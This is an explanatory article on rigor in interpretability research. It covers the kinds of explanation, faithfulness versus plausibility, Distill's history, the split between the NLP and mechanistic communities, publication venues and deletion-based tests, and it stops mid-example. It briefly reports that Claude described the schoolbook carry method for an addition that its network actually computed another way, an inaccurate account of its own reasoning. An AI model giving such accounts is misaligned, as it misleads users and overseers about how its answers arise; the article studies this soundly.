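# Rigor and publication norms in interpretability research

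## What does an interpretability paper claim, and why is the claim hard to check?

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms people can follow, how a trained AI model produces its outputs. Much of this work is also called "explainable AI". The models are mostly neural networks. A neural network turns its input (a photograph, a loan application, a sentence) into numbers, then multiplies and adds those numbers, layer after layer, using stored values called weights. A training program, not a person, sets the weights by running the network on many examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the right ones, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error.

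A language model is a network that learns to predict the next word of a text, and chatbots are built around one. Its developers can look up any number in the finished network and still not know how it works. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes experiments on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, attributes this to scale, since the strategies a model learns in training are encoded in the billions of computations it performs for every word it writes. An interpretability paper gives a much shorter description of those computations and claims that the description is true of the model.

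### The main kinds of explanation

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) sorts research on language models into four families: feature attribution, probing, mechanistic interpretability and explanation in natural language.

Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. For a sentence of *n* words, the result is a list of *n* numbers, which a researcher can draw as a heat map over the text. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes several ways to calculate these scores. The simplest deletes or masks one item and records the change in the output. If a model gives "approve" a probability of 0.80 with the applicant's income included and 0.55 with it masked, income scores 0.25. Other methods calculate how fast the output would change if the input changed slightly, or fit a small, readable model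 to the large model's behavior around a single case. Scores for single words can't represent relationships between words, which Sun illustrates with a fact-checking task. When the name "Rodney" appears in both a claim and the evidence for it, the match between the two may be what matters, but a list with one score per word can't show it.

While a network processes an input, each part of it produces numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from these activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A successful probe supports the claim that the activations contain this information, but the network may not use it.

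Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internal parts and how they combine to produce behavior. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers label a feature, for example "Texas", based on what activates it. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers believe carries out a particular behavior. In one example, Anthropic researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Dallas being in Texas, which fed into others for Austin being the capital of Texas. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

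That swap lets the paper make a causal claim. Two related interventions are common in this literature. Ablation removes or overwrites part of a network or its input to see how the output changes, and activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Anthropic acknowledges that even on short prompts its method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that some of what it finds may come from the tool rather than the model.

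The last kind of explanation, and the easiest to read, is the model's own account, either a chain of thought (reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer) or a justification that a user asks for afterwards. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude added 36 and 59 and got 95. Inside the network, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached the answer, Claude described the method taught in school, carrying the one. Anthropic guesses that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic separately. The conclusion that Claude's account was wrong depends on the internal analysis being right, and that analysis is itself an interpretability claim.

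*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) turns this into a general argument. When a model explains an answer it has already given, it produces the explanation through a second computation, which need not use whatever caused the answer. Reading more transcripts cannot show whether it did, because when an explanation omits a known cause of the answer, the text looks the same whether the second computation ignored that cause or used it without naming it.

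*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It tested whether a model could edit an input so that its own answer changed. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the success rate. Larger models are therefore better at identifying changes that would alter their own answers, but this doesn't establish that the explanation drew on the computation behind the original answer.

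All these are post-hoc explanations, produced after training for a model that wasn't designed to be understood. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, one simple or constrained enough that people can follow its computation, like a short decision tree or a scoring sheet that adds up points. Rudin, Chen and colleagues prefer such models for high-stakes decisions in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), and Rudin had already argued for them in a 2018 paper. Jacovi and Goldberg responded to the 2018 paper in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020; NLP is natural language processing), warning that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it. Their example is attention, which many language models use to weigh some words more than others. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation, but by 2019 several papers had cast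 doubt on that.

### Convincing and false

Jacovi and Goldberg's paper is also the standard source for the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, on which most later arguments about rigor depend. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, so an explanation can have either one without the other.

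In an invented example, a bank's model decides 1,000 loan applications, half from the north of a city and half from the south. Unknown to the bank, the model has learned only to approve northern postcodes and refuse southern ones. Of the 500 northerners, 450 earn more than $40,000; of the 500 southerners, only 50 do. An analyst who looks only at the financial fields on the form tries the rule "approve if income is above $40,000". It matches the model's decisions for the 450 richer northerners and the 450 poorer southerners, or 900 of the 1,000 applicants. The analyst reports that the model bases its decisions on income. A loan officer would believe this, because loan officers consider income themselves.

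The model refused a southerner with an income of $25,000. It still refuses if we change only the income on the form to $80,000, but it approves if we change only the postcode. Income plays no part in the decision, even though the explanation based on income was right about the outcome nine times in ten. If income and district had lined up perfectly, we could not have told the two rules apart from the 1,000 decisions alone. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the available evidence singles out one explanation among those that could be true.

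Rudin and colleagues say the news organization ProPublica made this mistake in a real case. By their account, ProPublica found that race mattered in an approximation to COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, and wrongly concluded that it mattered in the same way in COMPAS itself.

Jacovi and Goldberg also use a court example, warning that a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation will take the explanation for the model's real reasoning and may act on it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may therefore be worse than one nobody finds convincing. Language models have made this situation more common. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes the explanations that these models give of their own answers as highly plausible and questionably faithful, and cites experiments in which people often found them persuasive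 even when the answer was wrong.

### Why an accuracy claim is easier

Suppose the bank claims instead that its model predicts repayment correctly 87% of the time. It has a file of past loans, each labeled repaid or defaulted. A reviewer with access to the model and the file can check the figure by running the model on the loans and counting how many predictions match the labels. The reviewer can also compare the score with tossing a coin, which would be right about 50% of the time if half the borrowers in the file repaid.

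Researchers have no record of the true reasons behind a neural network's outputs to check an explanation against. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot supply these reasons, since anyone who understood the model well enough to label them would not need the explanation. People can write down the reasons they would have had themselves, but comparing an explanation with those measures only its plausibility. Researchers also have no ready-made lower bound for comparison, so they have to construct a random baseline by running the same analysis on a random network, component or label to see what result it gives when there is nothing to find.

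Accuracy claims have problems too, since a benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, argue that the field mostly equates rigor with correctly applied methods and large benchmarks. They say this leaves out other things, including "conceptual rigor", or saying clearly what a study investigates. This last omission matters a lot in interpretability, because two papers can both report impeccable experiments on "interpretability" but study different things.

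### Two early statements of the problem

Lipton (2016) made that complaint almost a decade earlier in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Papers repeatedly called their models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton wrote that either everyone agreed on a definition that no one had managed to write down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it had a "quasi-scientific character". Lipton's reading of the literature suggested the second.

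People wanted interpretability for different reasons, such as trust, clues about causes, fairness, or assurance that a model would still work in a new setting. In each case, they cared about something that the usual score, computed from predictions and true labels, did not measure. One of Lipton's examples, from work by Caruana and colleagues, is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than others. They were safer in the data because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have denied asthma patients the treatment that lowered their risk. An accuracy score on the old records would not have revealed this problem.

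The properties said to make a model interpretable were just as varied. Lipton separated transparency, meaning some grasp of how the model works, from post-hoc explanation. Transparency could mean that a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that each input and weight has a plain meaning, or that the training procedure provably settles on a unique solution. A linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, is transparent in the third sense, but with thousands of heavily processed inputs it fails the first two. The popular belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not is therefore true or false depending on which sense is meant. Lipton advised that any claim about interpretability should fix a specific definition, and that a paper offering post-hoc explanations should name an objective and show evidence of meeting it. Lipton also warned that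 anyone who tunes explanations to satisfy people may end up, deliberately or not, with ones that are "misleading but plausible".

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, took up the question of evidence. By interpretability they meant being able to explain a system, or present it, in terms that a person can understand, and they observed that existing evaluations came down to "you'll know it when you see it". In their place they proposed three levels of evaluation:

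- **Application-grounded** evaluation puts real users on the real task. Doctors make diagnoses with the explanations in front of them, and the researcher measures whether they catch more errors, ideally against how much explanations written by other people would have helped. It is slow and expensive, and gives the strongest evidence that an explanation does its job.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, so that lay volunteers can do it. They might pick the better of two explanations, or use an explanation to predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct.
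- **Functionally grounded** evaluation uses no people. It scores a formal stand-in, such as how few inputs a model uses. This is cheap, and makes most sense once earlier experiments with people have shown that the stand-in tracks something real.

They did not settle which stand-ins suit which applications. One way to find out would be to build a large table of real tasks against methods, with measured performance in each cell, though they conceded that filling it would take a lot of work because every cell needs its own experiment. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) counts both papers among the early calls for rigor and notes that definitions and aims were a key part of each.

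The three levels fit Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, which is about human understanding, better than they fit faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and they do better at their task. The system would pass an application-grounded evaluation even though its highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Asking people to predict the model's output comes closer to testing faithfulness, but the bank analyst's income rule would also score 90% on that test.

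### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Researchers can't rely on people to judge faithfulness, so they have to test it indirectly. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the existing tests rested on three assumptions, usually unstated, which they described but did not endorse.

The "model assumption" is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. This is doubtful, since two programs can sort a list by different procedures and return identical results. The "prediction assumption" is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The "linearity assumption" is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. The example of the matching "Rodney"s already casts doubt on this.

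Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of the three holds when language models explain themselves. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change the output. A model may also keep predicting a review's sentiment after someone has deleted every word that expressed sentiment.

Such assumptions are also much more useful for refuting an explanation method than for supporting one. A single counterexample refutes a method, while supporting it could require checking every possible input. Jacovi and Goldberg thought that counterexamples would always turn up, because an explanation is an approximation that discards information and so must differ from the model on some inputs. If the verdict can only be "faithful" or "not faithful", every method eventually fails, and researchers learn little from each new failure. They proposed asking how faithful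 a method is, and on which tasks and inputs. A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of movie reviews but not for answering questions, or reliable on one group of similar inputs but not on others.

This seems right, but a scale needs a quantity to measure, and Jacovi and Goldberg left finding one as a challenge to the community. The income rule shows why this is hard. Its 90% measures agreement with the decisions, which can look like a high degree of faithfulness even though the rule captures nothing of what caused them. Six years later, Sun still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. The available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and in Sun's experiments, training a model to do better on one test did not reliably improve its results on others.

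Some sceptics doubt that a better scale would help. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, reports the view that as models grow more complex, faithful explanations of them must grow too, until the explanations are useless to people. Potts answers that neural networks are closed systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. This is a fair reason to keep trying, but it doesn't establish how short a faithful explanation can be.

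### How machine learning publishes

Machine learning is unusual among the sciences in publishing mainly through annual conferences. Authors submit complete papers by a deadline, a few volunteer reviewers read each one, and the organizers publish the accepted papers in the proceedings. The big conferences are archival, meaning that their papers count as formally published and cannot be published again elsewhere. Conferences also host workshops, which are smaller meetings on one topic with lighter review. Many workshops are non-archival, so authors can present early work there and submit it to a conference later. Journals play a smaller role. They accept submissions all year and can require several rounds of revision.

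Most papers are public before peer review, because authors post them as preprints on a server such as arXiv, which screens submissions but does not send them to reviewers. Interpretability researchers also publish directly on laboratory websites and online forums, where any criticism appears in the comments.

Lipton's paper appeared at a 2016 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, and Doshi-Velez and Kim circulated theirs as a preprint. Jacovi and Goldberg posted a preprint in April 2020 and published the paper in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics that July. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey of the field by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), came out as a preprint in January 2025, was announced on the forum LessWrong, and appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September. Anthropic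 published its account of Claude on its own website, and a copy on the Alignment Forum links to the two full papers, which are on a separate site for interpretability work.

Sun's thesis gives an idea of what is normal for a young researcher in 2026. Five of its six papers appeared first as preprints and later in a conference or journal, and the sixth is so far only a preprint. One of the five, on explaining uncertainty in automated fact-checking, had been public for fourteen months when the conference version came out.

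## Where is interpretability research published, and what does each route check?

Much of the best-known interpretability research was published outside the usual path from preprint to conference paper. Some appeared in Distill, an online journal that lasted four years. When Distill closed, some of the same people began publishing on a company website. Other researchers posted on forums or set up their own workshops. These routes differ in who looks at a paper before other researchers start relying on it and how much those people can check.

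### Distill, 2017 to 2021

The journal Distill opened on March 20, 2017, with Chris Olah and Shan Carter of Google Brain as its founding editors. In *Distill*, a blog post announcing the launch, Nielsen (2017) complained that most academic journals were "stuck in the early 1900s". Distill articles were web pages instead of PDFs. They could contain interactive diagrams and, ideally, the model itself, so that readers could change something and watch the result. This suits interpretability well because a reader who can browse hundreds of images that activate a neuron depends less on the few that the author picked.

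Distill's editors thought good explanations and visualizations were going unrewarded because universities didn't see them as real publications. So they gave Distill the usual features of a journal, including peer review and a listing in Google Scholar. They also refused articles that had appeared elsewhere in much the same form, so that nobody could dismiss a Distill article as the blog post accompanying a preprint.

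According to the instructions for authors on Distill's website, an editor took one to four weeks to decide whether a submission was suitable, and peer review then took one to three months. Reviewers judged whether an article advanced the field's discussion and how well it communicated. They also judged its scientific integrity, including whether the general description matched the results and whether the authors were open about weaknesses. The whole process took place on GitHub, a code-sharing site. When the editors accepted an article, they made its whole file history public, including the reviews. Readers could raise problems after publication, and if the author ignored a serious one, the editors could display it in the article's margin.

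Distill had published 12 papers by August 2018. The editors' update in Distill (2018) reported more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper, which would have put the journal in the top 2% of journals in a standard index. The editors called this comparison somewhat unfair, because it is easier to publish mostly influential papers when publishing very few. One or two highly cited papers can also raise an average over 12 papers. The editors were volunteers with full-time research jobs, and helping authors with writing and design could take them 20 to 80 hours per article.

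The editors dropped the mentoring policy that year. They also made rules for bringing in independent editors, since the field was so small that they often knew the authors. Despite these changes, the editors announced in July 2021 that the journal would pause for a year (Distill, 2021), and the pause became indefinite.

Their main reason was that the idea behind the journal had failed. Institutions that were open to unusual formats took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and conservative ones did not change their minds because a journal had published them. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field, accidentally illustrates this by calling Distill's best-known articles on neural networks "a series of blogposts". The editors had also overestimated how much the lack of a venue kept people from writing such articles. Effort was the bigger obstacle, since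 a typical article took its authors over 100 hours and few people had both the scientific and the design skills.

The other reasons concerned the editors' role. An editor who had spent 50 hours improving an article then had to decide whether to reject it. That much help often amounted to co-authorship, and a co-author can't judge an article independently. The editors were also among the few people who wanted to write such articles, so they wrote a fair share of what Distill published, and critics saw favoritism. To avoid that impression, the editors held back several of their own articles that they thought readers would have valued. Several volunteers burned out, and reviewing slowed until it resembled reviewing at an ordinary journal.

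### Should most papers skip the journal?

In their closing statement, the editors explained why the journal had stopped and argued that authors should publish most papers themselves, on a server like arXiv or on a website built for the purpose.

Distill's editors acknowledged that journal review can stop false or irreproducible results, save readers time, give junior researchers feedback they might not get elsewhere, and push groups at different institutions to engage with each other's criticism. But they doubted that journals did these things well enough to justify the labor. For every paper where misinformation would harm the public, they argued, there are thousands read only by the few researchers a journal would ask to review them. It was also unclear how many errors reviewers caught. Authors already asked colleagues for comments before submitting, and the editors thought this informal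 review worked better because the author wants it done quickly and the colleague is trying to help. They would have reserved formal review for controversial and important papers. When Distill published discussions of such papers, reviewers were willing to spend "orders of magnitude more energy" than usual.

Some self-published research has held up. In 2023, Anthropic posted promising results with sparse autoencoders on its own website, and they inspired what Saphra and Wiegreffe call a flurry of follow-up work. Researchers evidently judged the results worth their time without journal review.

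Distill's closure is weak evidence about whether checking claims is worth the effort. Much of the work that exhausted its editors was teaching people to write and draw, and a journal that only checked claims would need far fewer hours per paper. The editors also gave no count of the errors their reviewers had found or missed.

Relying on colleagues works best for people who have the right colleagues. The editors suspected that journals were not an effective way to help junior researchers, but did not say what would replace them. The author also chooses whom to ask and can ignore the answers. This does limited harm when the claim is about accuracy, since a stranger with the model and the test data can rerun the test. But the analyst who thought the bank's model relied on income could have shown the rule to ten loan officers and had all ten approve it, because finding the mistake required somebody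 to think of changing the postcode.

Saving review for important papers also means reviewing them late, because other people have already built on a paper by the time everyone agrees it is important. The editors seem to have been right that researchers can distribute their work without journals, but too optimistic about where the criticism would come from.

### Why two communities study the same questions

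In the years since then, one group of interpretability researchers worked largely outside academic publishing and another inside it, which allows a partial test. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how this split came about.

The older group comes from natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. By 2016 its members were publishing analyses of what neural networks represent about grammar. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL added a separate submission track for interpretability to its main conference.

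Olah coined the newer group's name, "mechanistic interpretability". The term first appeared publicly in Distill's Circuits thread, a series of articles from 2020 and 2021 about networks that classify images. Interpretability for images then mostly meant heat maps over pixels, and Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from those. The approach was new in computer vision. Researchers from the thread moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021, but the approach was much less new in NLP, where researchers had already spent years studying neurons, attention and internal representations.

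Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, or even from outside machine learning. They often joined because they believed that language models could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on blogs and forums, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the wider AI safety community opposed publication because they thought it would help others build dangerous systems. Many NLP researchers did not know that this second community was growing, and the newcomers may have taken the NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

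As a result, mechanistic interpretability researchers sometimes missed earlier work. In 2022 Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, wrote a popular guide to it that credited activation patching to a paper from that year, although two other groups had applied the method to neural networks in 2020. When the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that they were reinventing existing tools. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one 2023 paper ignored about five years of earlier work, including direct precedents and better baselines. The missing baselines are the more serious part of this complaint, because a team that compares its method with a weak alternative may report an improvement that isn't real. NLP researchers had also argued at length about what probes show without proper controls and causal tests, and Saphra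 and Wiegreffe see many of the same criticisms being made again about sparse autoencoders.

The word "mechanistic" now has several meanings. In its strict sense, it describes research that identifies the causal steps inside a network between input and output. People also use it for any research that examines a model's internals, for anything written by members of the newer community, and sometimes for interpretability in general. Readers therefore can infer little from the label about what kind of evidence a paper contains.

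Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older community, although they consulted Olah and Nanda. Their evidence for the quarrel is mainly social media posts, which show that people were annoyed but not how often papers overlooked earlier work. The complaints continued after the newcomers started submitting to conferences, so peer review did not solve the problem by itself.

### The main routes compared

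Times in this table run from submission to decision.

| Route | Who checks the work | Archival? | Time | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company website | Colleagues, sometimes invited outsiders | No | Up to the company | Objections from people the company didn't ask |
| LessWrong, Alignment Forum | Any reader who decides to comment | No | None | Posts that nobody examines; earlier academic work |
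| BlackboxNLP, full papers | Volunteer specialists | Yes | 7½ weeks (2026) | Errors that show up only on rerunning the experiments |
| Mechanistic interpretability workshops | Volunteers, many of them authors in the field | No | 3½ weeks (2024), 5 weeks (2026) | Problems in appendices; assumptions the whole field shares |
| Main conferences | Volunteers from a very large pool | Yes | About 3 months | Earlier work in neighboring fields; errors in code |
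| World Conference on Explainable AI, FAccT | Researchers in explanation, or in technology and society | Yes | A few months | Detailed claims about circuits |
| *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* | Volunteers matched to the paper | Yes | 2 months or more | Errors in code |

### Publishing on a company's own site

Anthropic's researchers began publishing on their own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, in December 2021, five months after Distill went on hiatus. According to the site's introduction, they would previously have submitted to Distill, but instead followed the example of the researcher David Ha, who builds a separate website for each project. Distill's editors had recommended Ha's example in their closing statement.

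By November 2025, Anthropic was listing full papers there alongside "preliminary notes" and 17 collections of short updates. Distill's editors had worried in 2018 that their standards encouraged people to withhold early results, and the short updates are one way to share them. In *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), the Anthropic team asks readers to treat the contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

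One item in that update describes a sparse autoencoder that works on the average of all the activations in one turn of a conversation, instead of on each word or word fragment separately as usual. The new features were worse at identifying a particular turn among ten (74% against 95%), but a language model judge chose them 77% of the time as the more complete description of a turn. The judge was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the activations came from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model from another company. A conference reviewer would probably have asked whether one language model's choices show anything about what another one computes. The result is reasonable to publish with a warning, but people who cite the 77% can easily leave out the warning.

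For one major paper in 2026, Anthropic arranged something much closer to peer review by inviting outside experts to comment and publishing what they wrote. The paper argued that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a small "workspace" of concepts that it can put into words and use flexibly, similar to one that some neuroscientists think underlies human consciousness. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who developed that theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, contributed to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

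Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discussed the report with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey in several rounds in May and June, while the team was still revising it. They objected that the report hadn't shown whether a concept enters the workspace all at once or gradually. They also thought a capacity of about 25 concepts was suspiciously high, since most estimates for human working memory are three or four. The team added analyses on both points. When the evidence was ambiguous, the model's early layers represented the ambiguity, and the workspace in later layers quickly settled on one possibility. The 25 or so concepts turned out to belong to about six coherent ideas. Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, contributed a commentary that included an independent replication of some findings on a model with public weights.

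Few conference papers get this much attention, and the commentaries resemble what Distill's editors had in mind for important work. But Anthropic chose the commentators, and two of them had a stake in the theory behind the workspace that the paper reported finding in Claude. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, an uninvited critic attacked the method used to identify the workspace. The paper's other experiments depend on that method. The critic also found the paper too big to answer fully in good time, and complained that the difference between press releases and research was shrinking. A journal's reviewers might have raised the same objection to the method before the announcement.

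Outsiders can't examine Claude's activations. Anthropic released code and a demonstration that run on other companies' open models, and several organizations have together replicated and extended its earlier work on tracing circuits, as Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe. A result on an open model makes the method more credible but doesn't check the specific claims about Claude.

Anthropic also decides which of its results outsiders see. Olah explained in a forum comment that the company treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities, and has a formal review procedure for difficult cases. That review concerns whether a result is dangerous, not whether it is true. Readers cannot know whether the unpublished results would have changed their view of the published ones.

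### Forums

LessWrong is a discussion site where anyone can submit a post, although moderators screen new users. The Alignment Forum is its companion site, where only approved members can post directly. Readers of both sites vote and comment on posts. Posting on these sites is the fastest route to publication. As on Distill, objections appear on the same page as the claim, and the author can answer them or correct the post.

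The weakness of forum posts is that nobody is assigned to read them. Of five posts from 2021 to 2023 listed on one of LessWrong's index pages on transformer circuits, one had 15 comments and the other four had three in total. This is a tiny sample, and several of the posts are tutorials, which give people less to argue about than new results do. Still, readers can't tell from a lack of comments whether a post is correct or has errors that nobody took the trouble to find. They can't rely on votes either, because people can vote for a post that is useful or well written without having checked it.

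The comments also depend on who takes part in the forum. When most mechanistic work appeared on forums, most of the NLP researchers who could have pointed to earlier versions of a method did not take part.

### Workshops

BlackboxNLP is unusual among workshops because its full papers are archival. They go through double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. Authors can also submit a two-page abstract of unfinished work or of work that has appeared elsewhere. Abstracts are non-archival and get a lighter check. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) gives a July 17 deadline for direct submissions and lists September 8 as the decision date. That year the organizers also added a track for reproducing earlier results.

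The eighth BlackboxNLP workshop took place in Suzhou, China, in November 2025. According to the front matter of the proceedings, BlackboxNLP (2025), the organizers accepted 57 of 99 submissions: 28 full papers, 26 abstracts and three entries for a shared task, in which teams work on the same problem. The workshop is therefore not very selective. The proceedings name 53 reviewers, at least six of whom also had papers in the volume. This is normal in a specialized field, and it means the reviewers know the earlier literature. But they rely mainly on what the authors report, because a reviewer with several papers to read can rarely rerun an experiment.

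The BlackboxNLP organizers struggled for years to attract the mechanistic interpretability community. Belinkov publicly invited its members to submit, and the 2023 workshop included a panel on the divide, but Saphra and Wiegreffe report that mechanistic researchers still preferred general machine learning conferences and new workshops of their own. An ACL policy on preprints, which the association has since changed, also discouraged them from submitting. The separation was less strict by 2025. *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (Belinkov, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) includes a paper co-written by Anthropic's Lindsey on software for finding circuits.

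The mechanistic community got its own academic workshop in July 2024, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna. A forum post, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), called it a "lagging indicator" that the subject was gaining legitimacy as an academic field. That first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) accepted 93 papers, about two-thirds of the more than 140 submissions reported on a later page from the workshop.

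Reviewing was double-blind and quick, with decisions 25 days after the deadline. Authors could attach appendices of any length, but the organizers did not expect reviewers to read them. This leaves a gap in the review of interpretability papers, because authors often use the appendix for control experiments and examples that didn't fit their explanation. The workshop was also non-archival, so the accepted version may differ from the one people eventually cite.

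The second workshop, at NeurIPS in late 2025, had stricter rules on honesty. The organizers said in an email to subscribers (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Reminder*, 2025) that they would reject papers that downplayed or omitted significant limitations. They would accept papers with inconclusive results if the authors clearly documented the strengths and weaknesses. They also invited replications and critiques, and said reviewers would evaluate papers for reproducibility.

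The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) recruited reviewers by appealing to people who had written a mechanistic interpretability paper and by asking the first authors on submissions to volunteer. People who do this research know where the difficulties are, but if most of them skip a particular control in their own papers, they are unlikely to demand it in somebody else's.

In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for a third workshop, at ICML 2026 in Seoul, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report that more than 600 people attended an earlier one. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's announcement, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), allowed five weeks between the deadline and the decisions, and welcomed papers that the main conference had already accepted. For those papers, the workshop was more a way to reach specialists than a second check.

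A workshop's rule about limitations lasts only as long as its organizers keep the rule and the conference keeps accepting the workshop. Organizers have to apply for each edition, and competition has become much tougher. ICML (2026) received 247 workshop proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and selected 44.

### Main conferences and journals

The main conferences receive too many submissions for organizers to find a specialist reviewer for every paper. ICML 2026 received 23,918, according to Heidelberg University's announcement *ICML 2026* (2026). Even at three reviews per paper, that requires nearly 72,000 reviews within a few months. An interpretability paper may go to a reviewer who knows machine learning well but has never heard of the NLP work it repeats. The ACL's separate track reduces this problem because editors who know the subject can choose the reviewers.

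Acceptance at any of these conferences means that a few reviewers found the paper convincing, novel and important enough, but they rarely ran the code. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field still has no standard system for auditing experiments. They point to two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behavior. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared because their methods were inconsistent. A reviewer who saw only one of the two papers would have had little chance of noticing the inconsistency.

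Two other conferences focus on the people who receive explanations. The World Conference on Explainable AI began in 2023 and publishes its proceedings with Springer. FAccT, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, draws lawyers and social scientists as well as computer scientists. Reviewers at both are well placed to ask whether an explanation would help a rejected loan applicant, but they are probably less likely to spot a flaw in an activation patching experiment. Mechanistic researchers have mostly published elsewhere.

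The review criteria of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) suit this field's problems unusually well. Reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested in the findings. They don't require novelty or likely impact, so a careful replication or a negative result has a better chance than at a conference where papers compete for places. The editors aim to decide in about two months, though revisions can take much longer. Reviews of accepted papers are public, as they were at Distill.

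Authors from both communities have also published in the journal. For example, Sharkey and colleagues' survey of open problems has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities.

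## How can an explanation of a single output be tested?

Papers on feature attribution submitted to most of these venues contain much the same evidence. Researchers delete the inputs that their method scored highest, run the model again and report how much its output changed. If the model depended on those inputs, the change should be large.

### Deletion tests

The usual formulas for text come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Suppose an explanation picks out some words, *r*, from a text, *x*, and let *p* be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction. Then:

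comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output's probability when the selected words are removed, so a faithful explanation should score high. Sufficiency is the drop when only the selected words remain, so a faithful explanation should score low, despite the name.

Most attribution methods score every word instead of selecting a few, which leaves the tester to decide how many words count as selected. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) avoids a single cutoff by deleting more and more words and averaging the drops. If p₀ is the probability for the full text of N words, and pᵢ is the probability after i deletions, then:

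AOPC = [(p₀ − p₁) + (p₀ − p₂) + … + (p₀ − p_N)] / N

Deleting words from most to least important gives the AOPC version of comprehensiveness, and deleting them in the reverse order gives the AOPC version of sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues deleted words in batches (the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%) because their texts varied widely in length.

In a hypothetical example, a model reads "a truly brilliant film" and gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.90. An attribution method ranks the words, from most to least important, as "brilliant", "truly", "film", "a".

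| Words deleted | Most important first | Probability | Least important first | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a truly brilliant film | 0.90 | a truly brilliant film | 0.90 |
| 1 | a truly film | 0.60 | truly brilliant film | 0.90 |
| 2 | a film | 0.50 | truly brilliant | 0.90 |
| 3 | a | 0.50 | brilliant | 0.82 |
| 4 | (nothing) | 0.50 | (nothing) | 0.50 |

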